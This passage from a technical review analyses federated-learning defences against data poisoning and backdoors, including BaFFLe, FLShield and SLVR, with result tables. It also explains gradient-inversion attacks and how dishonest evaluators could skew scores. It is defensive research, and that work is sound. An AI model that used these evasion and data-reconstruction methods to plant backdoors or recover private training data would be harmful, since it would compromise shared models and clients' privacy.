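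A random draw may also include more than three liars. If ten of the 100 clients are hostile, at least four of the ten evaluators are hostile in about 0.8% of rounds, and this rises to 11% if 20 clients are hostile.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST

In the experiments, the attacker tried to replace the global model with a backdoored one by sending a single inflated update. None of the evaluators had images with the backdoor feature, so they could only notice side effects on ordinary images. For comparison, Andreina and colleagues also had the server run the same test alone on its own small dataset. The table gives the results for the split that left the server the least data (1% of CIFAR-10). A false positive is a clean round that the system rejects, and a false negative is a poisoned round that it accepts.

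| Dataset and window | False positives, clients | False positives, server alone | False negatives, clients | False negatives, server alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 1.4% | 17.1% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 2.9% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 30 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 20% | 40% |
| FEMNIST, 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| FEMNIST, 20 | 0% | 17.9% | 0% | 0% |
| FEMNIST, 30 | 0% | 22% | 10% | 0% |

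With a window of 20, the evaluators caught every attack and rejected few clean rounds. The server alone caught attacks just as well but raised far more false alarms, since it had no other votes to check its own against.

The window length strongly affects how many attacks the test catches. On FEMNIST with a window of 10, the test flagged nothing, so every attack got through. But a longer window isn't always better. On CIFAR-10, a window of 30 let a fifth of the attacks pass, perhaps because a long history contains enough small outliers to make a new one look normal. An operator can't easily find the right length without staging attacks on the system, because a lack of alarms could mean either that the test is missing attacks or that there are none.

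Results were less sensitive to the quorum $q$. On FEMNIST, any $q$ from 3 to 9 gave perfect results, and on CIFAR-10, values from 5 to 7 worked well.

Andreina and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew $\ell$ and $q$ and adjusted the poisoned update until it passed the test on the attacker's own data. The evaluators missed 11% of these attacks in one of three divisions of CIFAR-10 and none in the other two. The server alone missed a third of them in two divisions. When the server and the clients both tested the model, they caught every attack. A plausible explanation is that the attacker can check its update only against its own images, and the evaluators have different ones.

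BaFFLe did worse in an outside test on CIFAR-10, reported in *CrowdGuard* (2022), which proposes a rival defence. The attack combined inflating the update with training the poisoned model to look normal, and the backdoor worked on 80% of the attacker's images. However, the test gave BaFFLe 30 clean rounds starting at round 100, when the model was probably less settled than BaFFLe assumes. *CrowdGuard* also argues that a good backdoor need not change the predictions on ordinary images at all, in which case an evaluator has nothing to detect.

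### Twenty old models per evaluator

Each model in the experiments is about 10 MB, so the history is about 200 MB per evaluator. Sending it to ten evaluators takes 2 GB per round, ten times the 200 MB transferred in an ordinary round with ten training clients. Andreina and colleagues expect compression to reduce the history to about 20 MB. A client that has taken part recently needs only the models it has missed, about nine on average if the server draws a tenth of the clients each round.

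Unlike in FedReview, each evaluator's workload does not depend on how many clients train, because there is only one candidate to test. The history reveals slightly more than ordinary training does, because an evaluator can subtract each model from the next to calculate the combined update of every round in the window, including rounds in which it took no part.

The clients chosen for the next round vote on the candidate, which saves a stage in each round. Each client tests the candidate and, if it finds nothing wrong, immediately starts training from it. If the quorum later rejects the candidate, those clients have trained from a model that the server no longer uses, so their work is probably lost too.

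### One bad update costs a whole round

BaFFLe either counts all the updates in a round equally or discards them all, so it doesn't reweight them individually. When the evaluators reject a candidate model, BaFFLe may discard nine honest clients' updates because of one hostile client.

If ten of 100 clients are hostile and the server picks ten clients per round, about 67% of rounds include at least one hostile client, the same share as for the groups of ten in the 2019 scheme. The table shows how this share grows with the number of hostile clients. It assumes that hostile clients attack whenever the server picks them and that the evaluators never make mistakes.

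| Hostile clients out of 100 | Rounds rejected | Rounds needed for 100 accepted ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 111 |
| 2 | 19% | 124 |
| 5 | 42% | 171 |
| 10 | 67% | 303 |
| 20 | 90% | 1,051 |

Larger rounds make this worse. If a server draws 100 phones from a very large population where 1% are hostile, 63% of rounds contain at least one hostile phone.

Rejecting the whole round may be acceptable for the attack BaFFLe was designed to stop. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor secretly may try only once or twice, and each failed attempt wastes one or two rounds. But an attacker who just wants to stop the training can send a crude update every time, and even perfect detection would then lead to every one of those rounds being rejected. Faulty data can have the same effect. If a clinic's mislabelled scans do enough damage, every round with that clinic fails, and if they do less, the clinic's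 update counts in full.

The attacker can keep trying because the server doesn't learn who was responsible. Xhemrishi and colleagues describe a range from testing each client separately to testing all of them as one group. BaFFLe is at the group end, which is the most private.

As in the 2019 scheme, the server could still use records of past rounds to identify a client that always attacks, since it knows which clients took part. But the server picks each client only once in ten rounds on average, so collecting ten results for each client takes about 100 rounds.

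### From feedback to individual weights

Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, use tests of the global model to set a weight for each client. Every client tests the current global model on its own data and reports how many images of each class it has and how many the model got right. The server pools these counts to estimate the model's accuracy $\hat A_k$ on each class $k$. If client $j$ reports an overall accuracy of $a_j$ and a share $\pi_{jk}$ of its images belongs to class $k$, its score is

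$$r_j = a_j - \sum_k \pi_{jk}\,\hat A_k$$

Suppose the model recognises 90% of cars and 60% of cats. A client that has only cats and reports 60% accuracy scores zero, which is normal. A client that has only cars and reports 60% accuracy scores −0.3, which suggests a problem with its labels. This test reverses BaFFLe's by using the global model to check the client's data. The server adjusts each client's weight over many rounds and excludes clients that keep looking suspicious.

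With eight of 20 clients swapping labels on moderately non-IID CIFAR-10 data, the method reached 72% accuracy, compared with 44% for plain averaging. It excluded all eight and none of the honest clients, so one bad client no longer caused the others' updates to be discarded.

A hostile client can fake its report by testing the model on the original, correct labels. As a second check, the server compares the directions of the clients' updates to the model's last layer. This check caught every lying client on moderately non-IID data, but on strongly non-IID data the two checks together caught only one of 24. The server must see each client's update to check and weight it, so the method doesn't keep individual updates private, as BaFFLe was designed to do.

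### Staked votes on a blockchain

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, also have clients vote on the combined model, but penalize them for mistakes. A blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, replaces the server. Each of 50 clients starts with 64 tokens. In every round, five clients propose updates, the other 45 vote, and all 50 stake tokens.

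A voter accepts the combined model if its score on the voter's own data is at least 95% of the previous round's score, and a simple majority decides. If the majority accepts the model, the proposers keep their stakes and share any tokens that earlier proposers lost. If the majority rejects it, all five proposers lose their stakes, including the honest ones. Voters in the minority forfeit their stakes to the majority. A client that can no longer pay the stake has to leave permanently.

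The penalties gradually separate attackers from honest clients. A hostile client's rounds fail more often, so on average it runs out of tokens sooner. Once the attackers are gone, they no longer cause rounds to fail.

The table gives accuracy for predicting loan defaults and the area under the ROC curve for recognising diseases in chest X-rays. This area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

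| Hostile clients | Loans, plain averaging | Loans, staked votes | X-rays, plain averaging | X-rays, staked votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.3% | 96.5% | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 94.6% | 96.9% | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 80.1% | 95.2% | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 70.9% | 95.5% | 0.483 | 0.673 |

Without an attack, plain averaging reached 97.5% and 0.695, so the scheme recovered most of the loss. But hostile clients voted honestly in these experiments. Dong and colleagues justify this with a proof that a dishonest vote loses the voter about 0.31 of a stake on average. The proof assumes that the share of voters who are hostile is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. It also assumes that attackers care about their tokens, but an attacker who wants to ruin the model may be willing to lose them.

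Honest proposers also lose their stakes when a round is rejected. With five hostile clients among the 50, an honest proposer shares its round with at least one of them 36% of the time, and with 20 hostile clients, 89% of the time. If the stake is 32 tokens, two rejected rounds use up the initial 64. Dong and colleagues found that a large stake can remove honest clients sooner when many others are hostile, while a small one slows the removal of attackers. FLock, a company that funded the research, kept the collective penalty in its own product. According to *Introducing FL Alliance*, every proposer in a round loses its stake if the vote is negative.

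The voting test is also much cruder than BaFFLe's. In one run with few hostile clients, the first rejection came at about round 32. If five of the 50 clients were hostile, the voters would have accepted about 13 earlier rounds that contained a poisoned update. Evidently, one bad update among five often lowers the score by less than 5%. With ten equally common classes and an accuracy of 90%, a model could lose 45 percentage points of accuracy on one class without failing the test. Small losses can also add up, since voters compare each model only with the previous one. A score that falls by 4% in each of ten rounds ends up a third lower without any votes against it.

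### Separate models for random groups

In Mazetto and Zarpelão's design, each client continues from the best of several group models, so there is no collective veto. If a group model is poisoned, honest clients don't choose it, and the other groups carry on. There is never a single combined model. To classify a new image after training, a client runs all the group models and takes the most common answer.

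In tests with four kinds of attack, the full defence did better than versions that left out either the choice of the best model or the final vote. On MNIST with 50 clients, it kept an F1 score above 0.8 even when 90% of the clients labelled every digit as 0.

Entirely honest groups are too rare to explain that last result. With five honest clients among 50, a random group of three has a 0.05% chance of being entirely honest. More likely, the hostile clients in this test poisoned their training but still honestly adopted the best model they received. The final group models are averages of the models that clients have adopted, so the attackers would have helped spread a good one. When hostile clients deliberately adopted the worst model instead, performance held up only until about half the clients were hostile, which is a more realistic limit.

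This design can also waste honest clients' work. The server draws the groups independently, so a client may be in several or in none. With 15 groups of three drawn from 50 clients, about 40% are in no group, and the server never uses their training. With 35 groups, that falls to 11%. The groups also stay the same throughout, so an honest client whose only group includes an attacker stays with that attacker, whereas the 2019 scheme would regroup it in the next round.

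More groups also increase traffic. If 50 clients each download 15 models, a round takes 750 downloads instead of 50, and 35 groups would take 1,750. Mazetto and Zarpelão found that the number of groups made little difference to robustness against attacks and recommend using few, but they did not measure how many clients' data went unused. They also did not test backdoors, where a poisoned group model could score as well as a clean one, giving clients no reason to avoid it.

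## FLShield: testing blended models and screening the evaluators' reports

FedReview shows evaluators each client's update, and BaFFLe shows them only the combined model. In their FLShield paper, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, Kabir and colleagues object to both approaches. A hostile evaluator who sees a client's update may be able to reconstruct the client's data from it. Testing only the combined model avoids this, but the whole round can then be lost because of one poisoned update. Kabir and colleagues call this choice the "validation subject dilemma".

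The FLShield paper also describes a "validation integrity dilemma", in which the server can't easily tell a false report from an honest one based on unusual data. The 2019 scheme has the same problem. FLShield deals with the first problem by mixing each update with similar ones before testing, and with the second by collecting detailed reports and discarding those that don't fit the rest.

### How an update can reveal training data

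Someone who has the global model and a client's update can try to reconstruct the client's training data. The attacker starts with a random image $x$, calculates the update $g(x)$ that training on it would produce, and repeatedly adjusts $x$ to minimise the distance between $g(x)$ and the observed update $g^*$. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, recovered high-resolution images in this way. They also found that averaging over several images or training steps does not by itself protect the data. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), researchers have since extended such attacks to large batches, to information gathered over several rounds, and to text.

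With some networks, the attacker can calculate the data directly. Suppose the first layer connects every input value to every neuron, and only one training image activates a particular neuron. The changes to that neuron's input weights are then the image's pixel values, all multiplied by the same number, and the change to its bias (a constant added to its input) is that number. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives the image. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, subtract each recovered image's contribution from the update, which often isolates further images. They recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128, without tampering with the model.

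Their attack requires a fully connected first layer and an update from a single training step, but clients in federated averaging usually take many steps. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested the guessing method on modern image classifiers and object detectors. They consider reconstruction improbable in realistic configurations, even when the client trained on only one image. However, they did not give the attacker a generative model trained on similar data, which can make such attacks considerably stronger, and they do not determine whether their result applies to data other than images.

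Even the possibility of a privacy leak can stop a project. Valadi and colleagues describe two Swedish healthcare providers that used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that one participant might reconstruct private information from another's model, and the project did not continue. A defence that gives clients' updates to other clients creates more opportunities for such reconstruction.

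### Mixing each update with similar ones

FLShield has two ways of making the models that evaluators test, which are called blends here. In the version for small systems, the server makes one blend for each client. With $s_{ij} = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j))$ as the similarity between two updates, the blend for client $i$ is

$$b_i = (1-\tau)\,\Delta_i + \tau\,\frac{\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}\,\Delta_j / \lVert \Delta_j \rVert}{\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij} / \lVert \Delta_j \rVert}$$

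and evaluators receive the model $w_t + b_i$. By default $\tau$ is 0.75, so the client's own update makes up 25% of the blend and the others make up 75%. Updates that point in the opposite direction contribute nothing. Dividing by the lengths prevents an inflated update from dominating other clients' blends.

The 2019 scheme mixes updates at random, so it often combines honest and poisoned ones. FLShield tries to keep them apart. For example, suppose a round has six honest and four hostile clients, all with updates of the same length. The similarity is 0.4 between two honest or two hostile updates and 0.1 between an honest and a hostile one. An honest client's blend then contains 12.5% poisoned material, and a hostile client's blend contains 75%. If all the similarities were equal, the shares would be 33% and 50%, and the test would have a much smaller difference to detect.

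The formula is undefined for an update that opposes all the others. If a lone attacker sends the reverse of the honest updates, all its similarities are zero and the fraction becomes zero divided by zero. An implementation needs a rule for this case, such as testing that update without blending it.

In the version for larger systems, the server groups similar updates using k-means, which clusters nearby points, and averages each cluster. It tries every number of clusters from two to half the number of clients and picks the one that gives the clearest separation. This takes fewer tests, but Kabir and colleagues warn that clusters in a small system may contain both honest and poisoned updates.

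### How much privacy the blends provide

Kabir and colleagues tried to reconstruct 50 CIFAR-10 images using Geiping and colleagues' method. They compared the original and reconstructed images with LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is zero for identical images. With batches of 16 images, the average score was 0.48 for a single client's update and 0.61 for a cluster average. The most successful reconstructions scored 0.13 and 0.53, respectively. Even when the attacker also knew the labels and some internal statistics of the network, the best scores were 0.09 and 0.48. Images reconstructed from the individual clients' blends were also unrecognisable.

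These tests attack one blend at a time, but a hostile evaluator may receive several, and hostile evaluators can share what they receive. Suppose that ten updates are equally long and equally similar to one another. Each blend then consists of 25% of one update and about 8.3% of each of the other nine. The average of the ten blends is the average update, and

$$6\,b_i - 5\,\bar b = \Delta_i$$

where $\bar b$ is that average. An evaluator with all ten blends can therefore recover every client's update exactly. Real updates aren't equally similar, so the result would be only approximate, but the blends clearly protect clients less when an attacker has several of them. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) describes a related attack by a server, which separates individual updates from sums collected over many rounds with the help of records of how often each client took part.

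An attacker can't separate a cluster average into individual updates this way, because each update is in only one cluster. However, FLShield limits the number of clusters but not their size, so a client whose update resembles no other could be alone in its cluster. Evaluators would then receive its update unmixed.

Mixing also gives little protection against the direct calculation. If each client takes a single training step, the average of five updates computed on 16 images each equals one update computed on all 80 images. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recover nearly all the images in batches of about this size, as long as the network has the kind of first layer they need.

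### Scoring each class by its loss

For each class $c$, evaluator $v$ measures how much the blend reduces the model's average loss on its own examples:

$$L_c(b_i, v) = \text{mean loss of } w_t \;-\; \text{mean loss of } (w_t + b_i)$$

Kabir and colleagues call this the loss impact per class. A positive value means the blend improves the model on that class. Each client reserves 30% of its data for testing and uses 10 to 30 examples per class. If it has fewer than 10 examples of a class, it leaves that entry blank.

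Loss can reveal damage that accuracy does not. Suppose the current model gives the label "car" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a car, and a poisoned blend lowers this to 0.6. Both models classify the picture correctly, so accuracy does not change, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

For each blend, the server averages the evaluators' results for each class and uses the worst average as the blend's score. The following example has three classes and two blends, where B contains updates from clients that labelled cars as trucks.

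| | Cars | Trucks | Birds | Mean | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the current model | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | | |
| Loss with blend A | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.69 | | |
| Loss with blend B | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.59 | | |
| Score of A | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Score of B | −0.12 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.03 | −0.12 |

B looks slightly better than A on the mean. The worst-class score shows the damage to the car class, and improvement on other classes cannot offset it. The geometric mean in the performance-weighting scheme serves a similar purpose, but its penalty for one bad class weakens as the number of classes grows, while the minimum's penalty does not.

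### From reports to the next global model

An evaluator's report has one number for each class of each blend, so ten blends and ten classes give 100 numbers. The server fills any blanks with estimates based on the other reports. To find outliers, it then fits an elliptic envelope, which is an ellipse-shaped boundary around most of the reports. It discards the reports outside the boundary and averages the others.

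Next, the server ranks the blends by their worst-class scores and keeps the top half. It then takes the original updates behind these blends, shortens any that are too long, and averages them with equal weights. The blends themselves aren't added to the global model. As in FedReview, an evaluator's report therefore only affects whether an update is included.

### Results with 40% hostile clients

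Kabir and colleagues used four datasets: F-MNIST (pictures of clothing), E-MNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10, and LOAN (loan records divided among 51 clients by US state). Forty percent of the clients were hostile. In the label-flipping attacks, these clients labelled coats as shirts, the digit 5 as 3, cars as trucks, and loans in good standing as defaults. In the backdoor attack, the attacker split a visual trigger into four parts and had each hostile client train on one part.

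They compared FLShield with FLTrust and with FLAME, which clusters the updates, removes those outside the main cluster, and adds noise to the combined model. The "perfect filter" in the table averages only the honest updates. Recall is the percentage of examples in the attacked class that the model still classified correctly, and backdoor success is the percentage of triggered inputs to which the model gave the attacker's label.

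| Method | Recall, F-MNIST | Recall, E-MNIST | Recall, CIFAR-10 | Recall, LOAN | Backdoor success, F-MNIST | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.9 | 64.4 | 50.7 | 47.6 | 56.2 | 66.3 |
| FLAME | 42.0 | 78.2 | 48.9 | 82.2 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| FLTrust | 59.7 | 98.7 | 57.2 | 89.1 | 6.5 | 20.2 |
| FLShield, clusters | 84.0 | 99.3 | 81.1 | 97.4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| FLShield, one blend per client | 81.0 | 99.1 | 83.6 | 97.7 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
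| Perfect filter | 82.0 | 99.3 | 83.6 | 95.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

FLShield's advantage is largest against label flipping. FLAME's clustering failed to separate the hostile updates in this attack, and its recall on CIFAR-10 was slightly below that of plain averaging. FLShield's main accuracy under label flipping stayed within about one percentage point of the perfect filter's.

FLShield did no better than rival defences against an untargeted attack in which hostile clients sent the reverse of the average honest update. On F-MNIST, its two versions reached 85.3% and 85.1% main accuracy, compared with 86.6% for FLAME and 86.0% for FLTrust. On CIFAR-10, all three defences reached about 80%, while plain averaging fell to 15%.

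FLShield beat the perfect filter in several cases. Kabir and colleagues suggest this may be because it also removes honest updates that don't generalise well. But the differences are small. The standard version's recall against label flipping on CIFAR-10 was 83.6% in one experiment and 88.7% in another, so a gain of one or two points could easily be chance.

### Which parts of the design matter

Kabir and colleagues tested FLShield on CIFAR-10 with individual parts replaced or removed. Removing the report screen had the largest effect. When hostile evaluators lied, removing it cut recall on the attacked class from 83.4% to 15.7%, much worse than the 50.7% that plain averaging achieved without any tests.

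The detection figures explain this result. The standard version removed every poisoned update and kept 86.67% of the honest ones, which fits a round of 25 clients, ten of them hostile, in which the server keeps 13 of the 15 honest updates. Without the screen, the server removed 10% of the poisoned updates and kept 26.67% of the honest ones, which corresponds to keeping nine poisoned updates and four honest ones. The lying evaluators had raised the attacker's share of the average from 40%, its share of the clients, to 69%.

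FLShield's performance also depended on how it scored the blends. When evaluators reported the change in accuracy for each class instead of the change in loss, 26% of the malicious blends passed, compared with none under the standard version, and recall fell to 25.3%. Ranking blends by the mean over all classes instead of the worst class lowered recall from 83.6% to 73.0%, and the server then missed about a fifth of the poisoned updates.

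Testing unblended updates ($\tau = 0$) made the defence fail. Kabir and colleagues explain that a model trained on one client's data generalises poorly, so evaluators rate honest models poorly too. But FedReview and the performance-weighting scheme also test unblended updates, and both worked in their own experiments. FLShield may have failed partly because it ranks each model only by its worst class, and a single client's model can easily do worse on one class out of ten by chance.

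The server also has good reason to return to the original updates after the test. When it averaged the accepted blends instead, their poisoned content was only 8.6%, but the backdoor still succeeded on 51% of triggered inputs, compared with 0.43% for the standard version. Plain averaging with 40% of the clients hostile gave a success rate of 66%, so cutting the poisoned share by almost four fifths lowered backdoor success by only 15 percentage points. This also raises doubts about the 2019 scheme, which adds the tested group averages to the global model and only halves a group's weight after one adverse report.

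Other choices had little effect. Three different outlier detectors gave identical detection rates, and even filling in blanks with a simple mean or median worked well. With ten evaluators the server caught 97.5% of the poisoned updates, and with 15 to 25 it caught all of them.

### Two attacks by dishonest evaluators

Kabir and colleagues designed two attacks on the report screen. In both, the hostile evaluators know how FLShield works and can estimate what the honest evaluators will report. Their false reports have to help poisoned blends reach the top half without triggering the outlier detector.

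In the adaptive attack, the hostile evaluators use an optimisation method to adjust their reports over 1,000 steps. It raises the scores of poisoned blends, lowers those of honest ones, and penalises any departure from the average honest report. In the other, which Kabir and colleagues call the advanced attack, the evaluators first run the tests honestly, then look for the smallest changes that would move poisoned blends above honest ones.

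Neither attack had much effect. Against label flipping, the server still removed every poisoned update under both attacks. The only clear change came from the advanced attack on the cluster version during a backdoor attack. The server then removed 90% of the poisoned updates instead of all of them and also removed 10% of the honest ones, but backdoor success rose only from 1.7% to 2.5%.

False reports are harder to hide when the damage is large. In the example above, honest evaluators give blend B a score of −0.12 for cars. If 40% of the reports are false, each liar has to report about +0.21 to raise the average to A's worst score of +0.01, and a report 0.33 away from the honest ones is likely to stand out. If the honest score were only −0.02, a report of +0.06 would be enough, and the difference of 0.08 might pass as normal variation. This fits the one partial success, since the gap between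 honest and malicious blends was smaller for the backdoor than for label flipping.

### Uneven data

An honest evaluator with unusual data could also look like an outlier. Kabir and colleagues tested this on F-MNIST by giving each client half its examples from one class and the rest from the others. The evaluators' data hardly affected their reports. Reports from two evaluators with the same main class differed by 0.0126 on average, compared with 0.0128 for two with different main classes. FLShield performed about as well as the perfect filter on this division of the data and on a second non-IID division.

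This was a fairly easy test, because every client had examples of every class. A client with 600 images reserved 180 for testing, about 90 from its main class and ten from each of the others, which was just enough to fill in the whole report. The honest clients had also trained on all ten classes.

*Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defences on harder divisions of the data among clients, using the same split-trigger backdoor with 30% of clients hostile. On CIFAR-10, FLShield worked when each client held three of the ten classes, but when each held only two, the backdoor succeeded on more than 93% of triggered inputs. FLShield also failed when class proportions varied strongly between clients. On CINIC-10, a larger and more varied set of photographs, it failed even with IID data.

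Under such conditions, honest updates can look as harmful as poisoned ones. A client that has only images of cars and trucks makes the model more likely to predict those two classes, which raises the model's loss on birds. This client may rank below a hostile one if each is judged by its worst class, because a backdoor can barely change the loss on ordinary images. Blending probably doesn't help much, since the most similar updates tend to come from clients missing the same classes.

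FLShield failed on LOAN in experiments by Ye and colleagues, although Kabir and colleagues had found that the cluster version held up against the backdoor there. Ye and colleagues trained a neural network, while Kabir and colleagues trained a decision tree. The share of hostile clients also differed (30% and 40%). Either result could depend on such details.

Kabir and colleagues also argue that a backdoor weak enough to pass the test won't work. In their experiments, poisoned blends got into the top half only when the attacker used very few poisoned examples per batch of 64. With four poisoned examples per batch, the backdoor succeeded on only 3.3% of inputs even under plain averaging. But on the difficult divisions of data used by Ye and colleagues, attackers who poisoned 20% of their data, or about 13 examples in 64, passed the test and planted a working backdoor. Ye and colleagues still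 recommend FLShield, along with FLAME and one other method, when clients' data differ only mildly.

### What keeping the top half costs

FLShield discards about half the updates regardless of how many are poisoned, so it discards more honest updates when there are fewer attackers. The table assumes 25 clients per round and a perfect ranking.

| Hostile clients among 25 | Honest updates discarded | Share of honest updates |
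|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 48% |
| 5 | 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 2 | 13% |

By comparison, FedReview's default cutoff removes about a quarter of the updates when nobody attacks. In the image experiments, losing them did little harm because the honest clients had similar data, so the remaining updates could replace the lost ones.

The cluster version drops a less predictable share of clients, because it keeps half the clusters and these can differ in size. If the server separates honest and hostile clients into two clusters, it can keep every honest client. But if there is no attack and the server finds clusters of 15 and 10 clients, it drops either 40% or 60% of them.

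The rule also requires hostile clients to be a minority in each round, which may not hold even if they are a minority of all clients. If 40 of 100 clients are hostile and the server draws 25 at random, at least 13 are hostile in about 12% of rounds. The server accepts 13 updates, but at most 12 are then honest, so at least one poisoned update gets in. Kabir and colleagues report no noticeable drop in performance on F-MNIST with up to 45% hostile clients. But their perfect detection rates suggest that each round had a fixed number of hostile clients, the kind of assumption that Chen and colleagues criticise in research on attacks.

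FLShield gives all the selected updates equal weight. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't use the scores it collects as weights, and suggest that graded weights could be useful in systems that reward clients for good data. FLShield is also limited to classification, because its scores need a fixed list of classes, which has no obvious equivalent in a system that generates text.

Testing the blends adds considerable traffic. If 25 clients train in a round and the server sends each blend to ten evaluators, the tests take 250 downloads, while the rest of the round takes 50 transfers. The cluster version would need at most 120 downloads for the tests. The server must also read every update to calculate the similarities. Kabir and colleagues propose splitting each update between two servers, which would calculate the similarities together without either seeing the whole update.

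### Its criticism of earlier schemes

The 2019 scheme and BaFFLe both measure errors separately for each class, so they can detect a label-flipping attack. Kabir and colleagues are therefore inaccurate when they write that neither method can detect targeted attacks that leave overall performance intact.

The criticism is fairer for backdoors, which may leave the accuracy of every class unchanged. The experiment that used accuracy instead of loss partly supports it, since 26% of the malicious blends passed. But that experiment used FLShield's own blends and ranking, and Kabir and colleagues did not test the 2019 scheme or BaFFLe. FLShield also tests blends on ordinary examples, so it can detect a backdoor only through side effects, although loss reveals smaller side effects than accuracy does.

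A stronger argument against random groups, which Kabir and colleagues do not mention, is that many honest updates share a group with a poisoned one. If 20 of 50 clients were hostile and each group had five members, a server that rejected every group containing a poisoned update would lose about 89% of the honest updates. With the same share of hostile clients, FLShield lost 13% of the honest updates in the experiments where honest and poisoned updates were different enough to separate.

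## SLVR: testing updates under encryption

FLShield's server normally has to read every client's update. *SLVR* (2025) tests each client's update on other clients' examples without showing either to anyone. A few computers run the test jointly on encrypted numbers and reveal only the combined result of the updates that pass.

### Masks hide good and bad updates alike

Secure aggregation makes testing difficult because it hides the individual updates that the server would need to check. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 7, 5 and 3, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. They agree on random masks of 40, 85 and 75, which add up to 200 and so cancel out. Each client adds its mask to its update, so the server receives 47, 90 and 78. These add up to 215, and the last two digits give the correct sum, 15. If A replaces its 7 with a poisoned 60, the server receives 0 instead of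 47 and cannot tell from that number that the update is poisoned.

BaFFLe avoids this problem by testing only the combined model, so one bad update can force it to discard a whole round. SLVR instead uses general-purpose secure computation. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) argue in *RoFL* that running the usual filters on hidden updates would require such computation, which they consider too resource-intensive to be practical.

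### Computing on numbers that nobody can see

The method starts with secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces. The next table shows this for a model parameter of 7 from one client and a pixel value of 5 from another. Again, only the last two digits of each sum are kept.

| | First share | Second share | Third share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | 35 | 81 | 91 | 07 |
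| Pixel | 62 | 12 | 31 | 05 |
| Column sum | 97 | 93 | 22 | 12 |

Any two shares in a row reveal nothing about the total, because the third could be anything. Three computers hold one column each. To add the secrets, each computer adds its own two numbers, and the results are shares of 12.

Calculating with shares in this way is called secure multi-party computation, or MPC. A neural network also has to multiply parameters by inputs, which takes more work. The product of the two secrets is (35 + 81 + 91) × (62 + 12 + 31), which expands into nine smaller products, some of which multiply shares from different columns. In the protocol that SLVR used for its timings, each computer, or node, therefore holds two columns. Node 1 has the first and second, node 2 the second and third, and node 3 the third and first. Each node can then calculate three of the nine products and add them up. The last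 two digits of the nodes' totals are 12, 75 and 48. These add up to 135, whose last two digits are 35, the product of the secrets 7 and 5.

After a multiplication, the nodes must exchange messages to restore the two-column arrangement. Comparisons take even more work. A program normally stops comparing two numbers at the first digit that differs, but as Lesaignoux and colleagues explain, stopping early would reveal something about the numbers, so the nodes must always do the maximum amount of work.

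Two nodes that pool their columns can read everything. The clients therefore have to trust that at least two of the three nodes will not collude.

### From shares to a weight

Let $K$ be the number of clients and $m$ the most that the operator expects to be hostile. In each round, every client sends the nodes shares of its update and of a random sample of its training examples. The nodes draw a committee of $2m+1$ clients for each update. With $K=100$, $m=10$ and ten hostile clients, a committee has 21 members, of whom at least 11 are honest. The nodes evaluate the update on the members' examples, and the members do no evaluation themselves.

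Let $V_j$ be the sample from committee member $j$, and $A(w, V_j)$ the share of it that model $w$ classifies correctly. The score of update $\Delta_i$ on this sample is

$$s_{ij} = A(w_t + \Delta_i,\, V_j) - A(w_t,\, V_j)$$

As in the 2019 scheme, the comparison with the current model corrects for some evaluators having harder images than others. The nodes sort the $2m+1$ scores, drop the $m/2$ lowest and the $m/2$ highest, and average the remaining $m+1$ to get $s_i$. The weight is then

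$$b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i \text{ is among the } K-m \text{ highest and } \lVert\Delta_i\rVert < \lambda \cdot \text{median}_k \lVert\Delta_k\rVert \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the operator chooses $\lambda$. The size limit is most useful in early rounds, when accuracy is an unreliable sign of poisoning. Later the accuracy test becomes more informative.

The nodes multiply each client's contribution by its hidden $b_i$, add the products and reveal only the sum. The printed protocol adds whole models and omits the division needed to get an average. The right divisor isn't obvious, because the size limit may remove some of the $K-m$ best updates and the number removed is hidden from the server. Dividing by $K-m$ could therefore shrink the global model, as in the whole-model reading of the 2019 equation. The nodes could avoid this by adding updates instead of whole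 models, or by revealing the number of accepted clients.

### Some false scores survive the trimming

The committee size guarantees an honest majority, but a hostile minority can still skew the trimmed mean. With 21 scores, the nodes drop only the five highest and the five lowest. If six members are hostile and all manage to give a poisoned update the maximum score of +1, one of those scores survives the trimming. If the ten honest scores left average −0.05, the update's final score is about +0.045. Late in training, when even good updates barely improve the model, that score would rank the poisoned update near the top.

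If the nodes draw each committee from the other 99 clients, a poisoned update's committee has six or more hostile members only about 0.3% of the time. But with 20 hostile clients and committees of 41, the nodes drop ten scores at each end, and the chance that a false score survives is about 9%. A median would be safer, because with an honest majority it always lies within the range of the honest scores. It would add no extra computation, since the nodes already sort the scores.

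### Lying with data instead of reports

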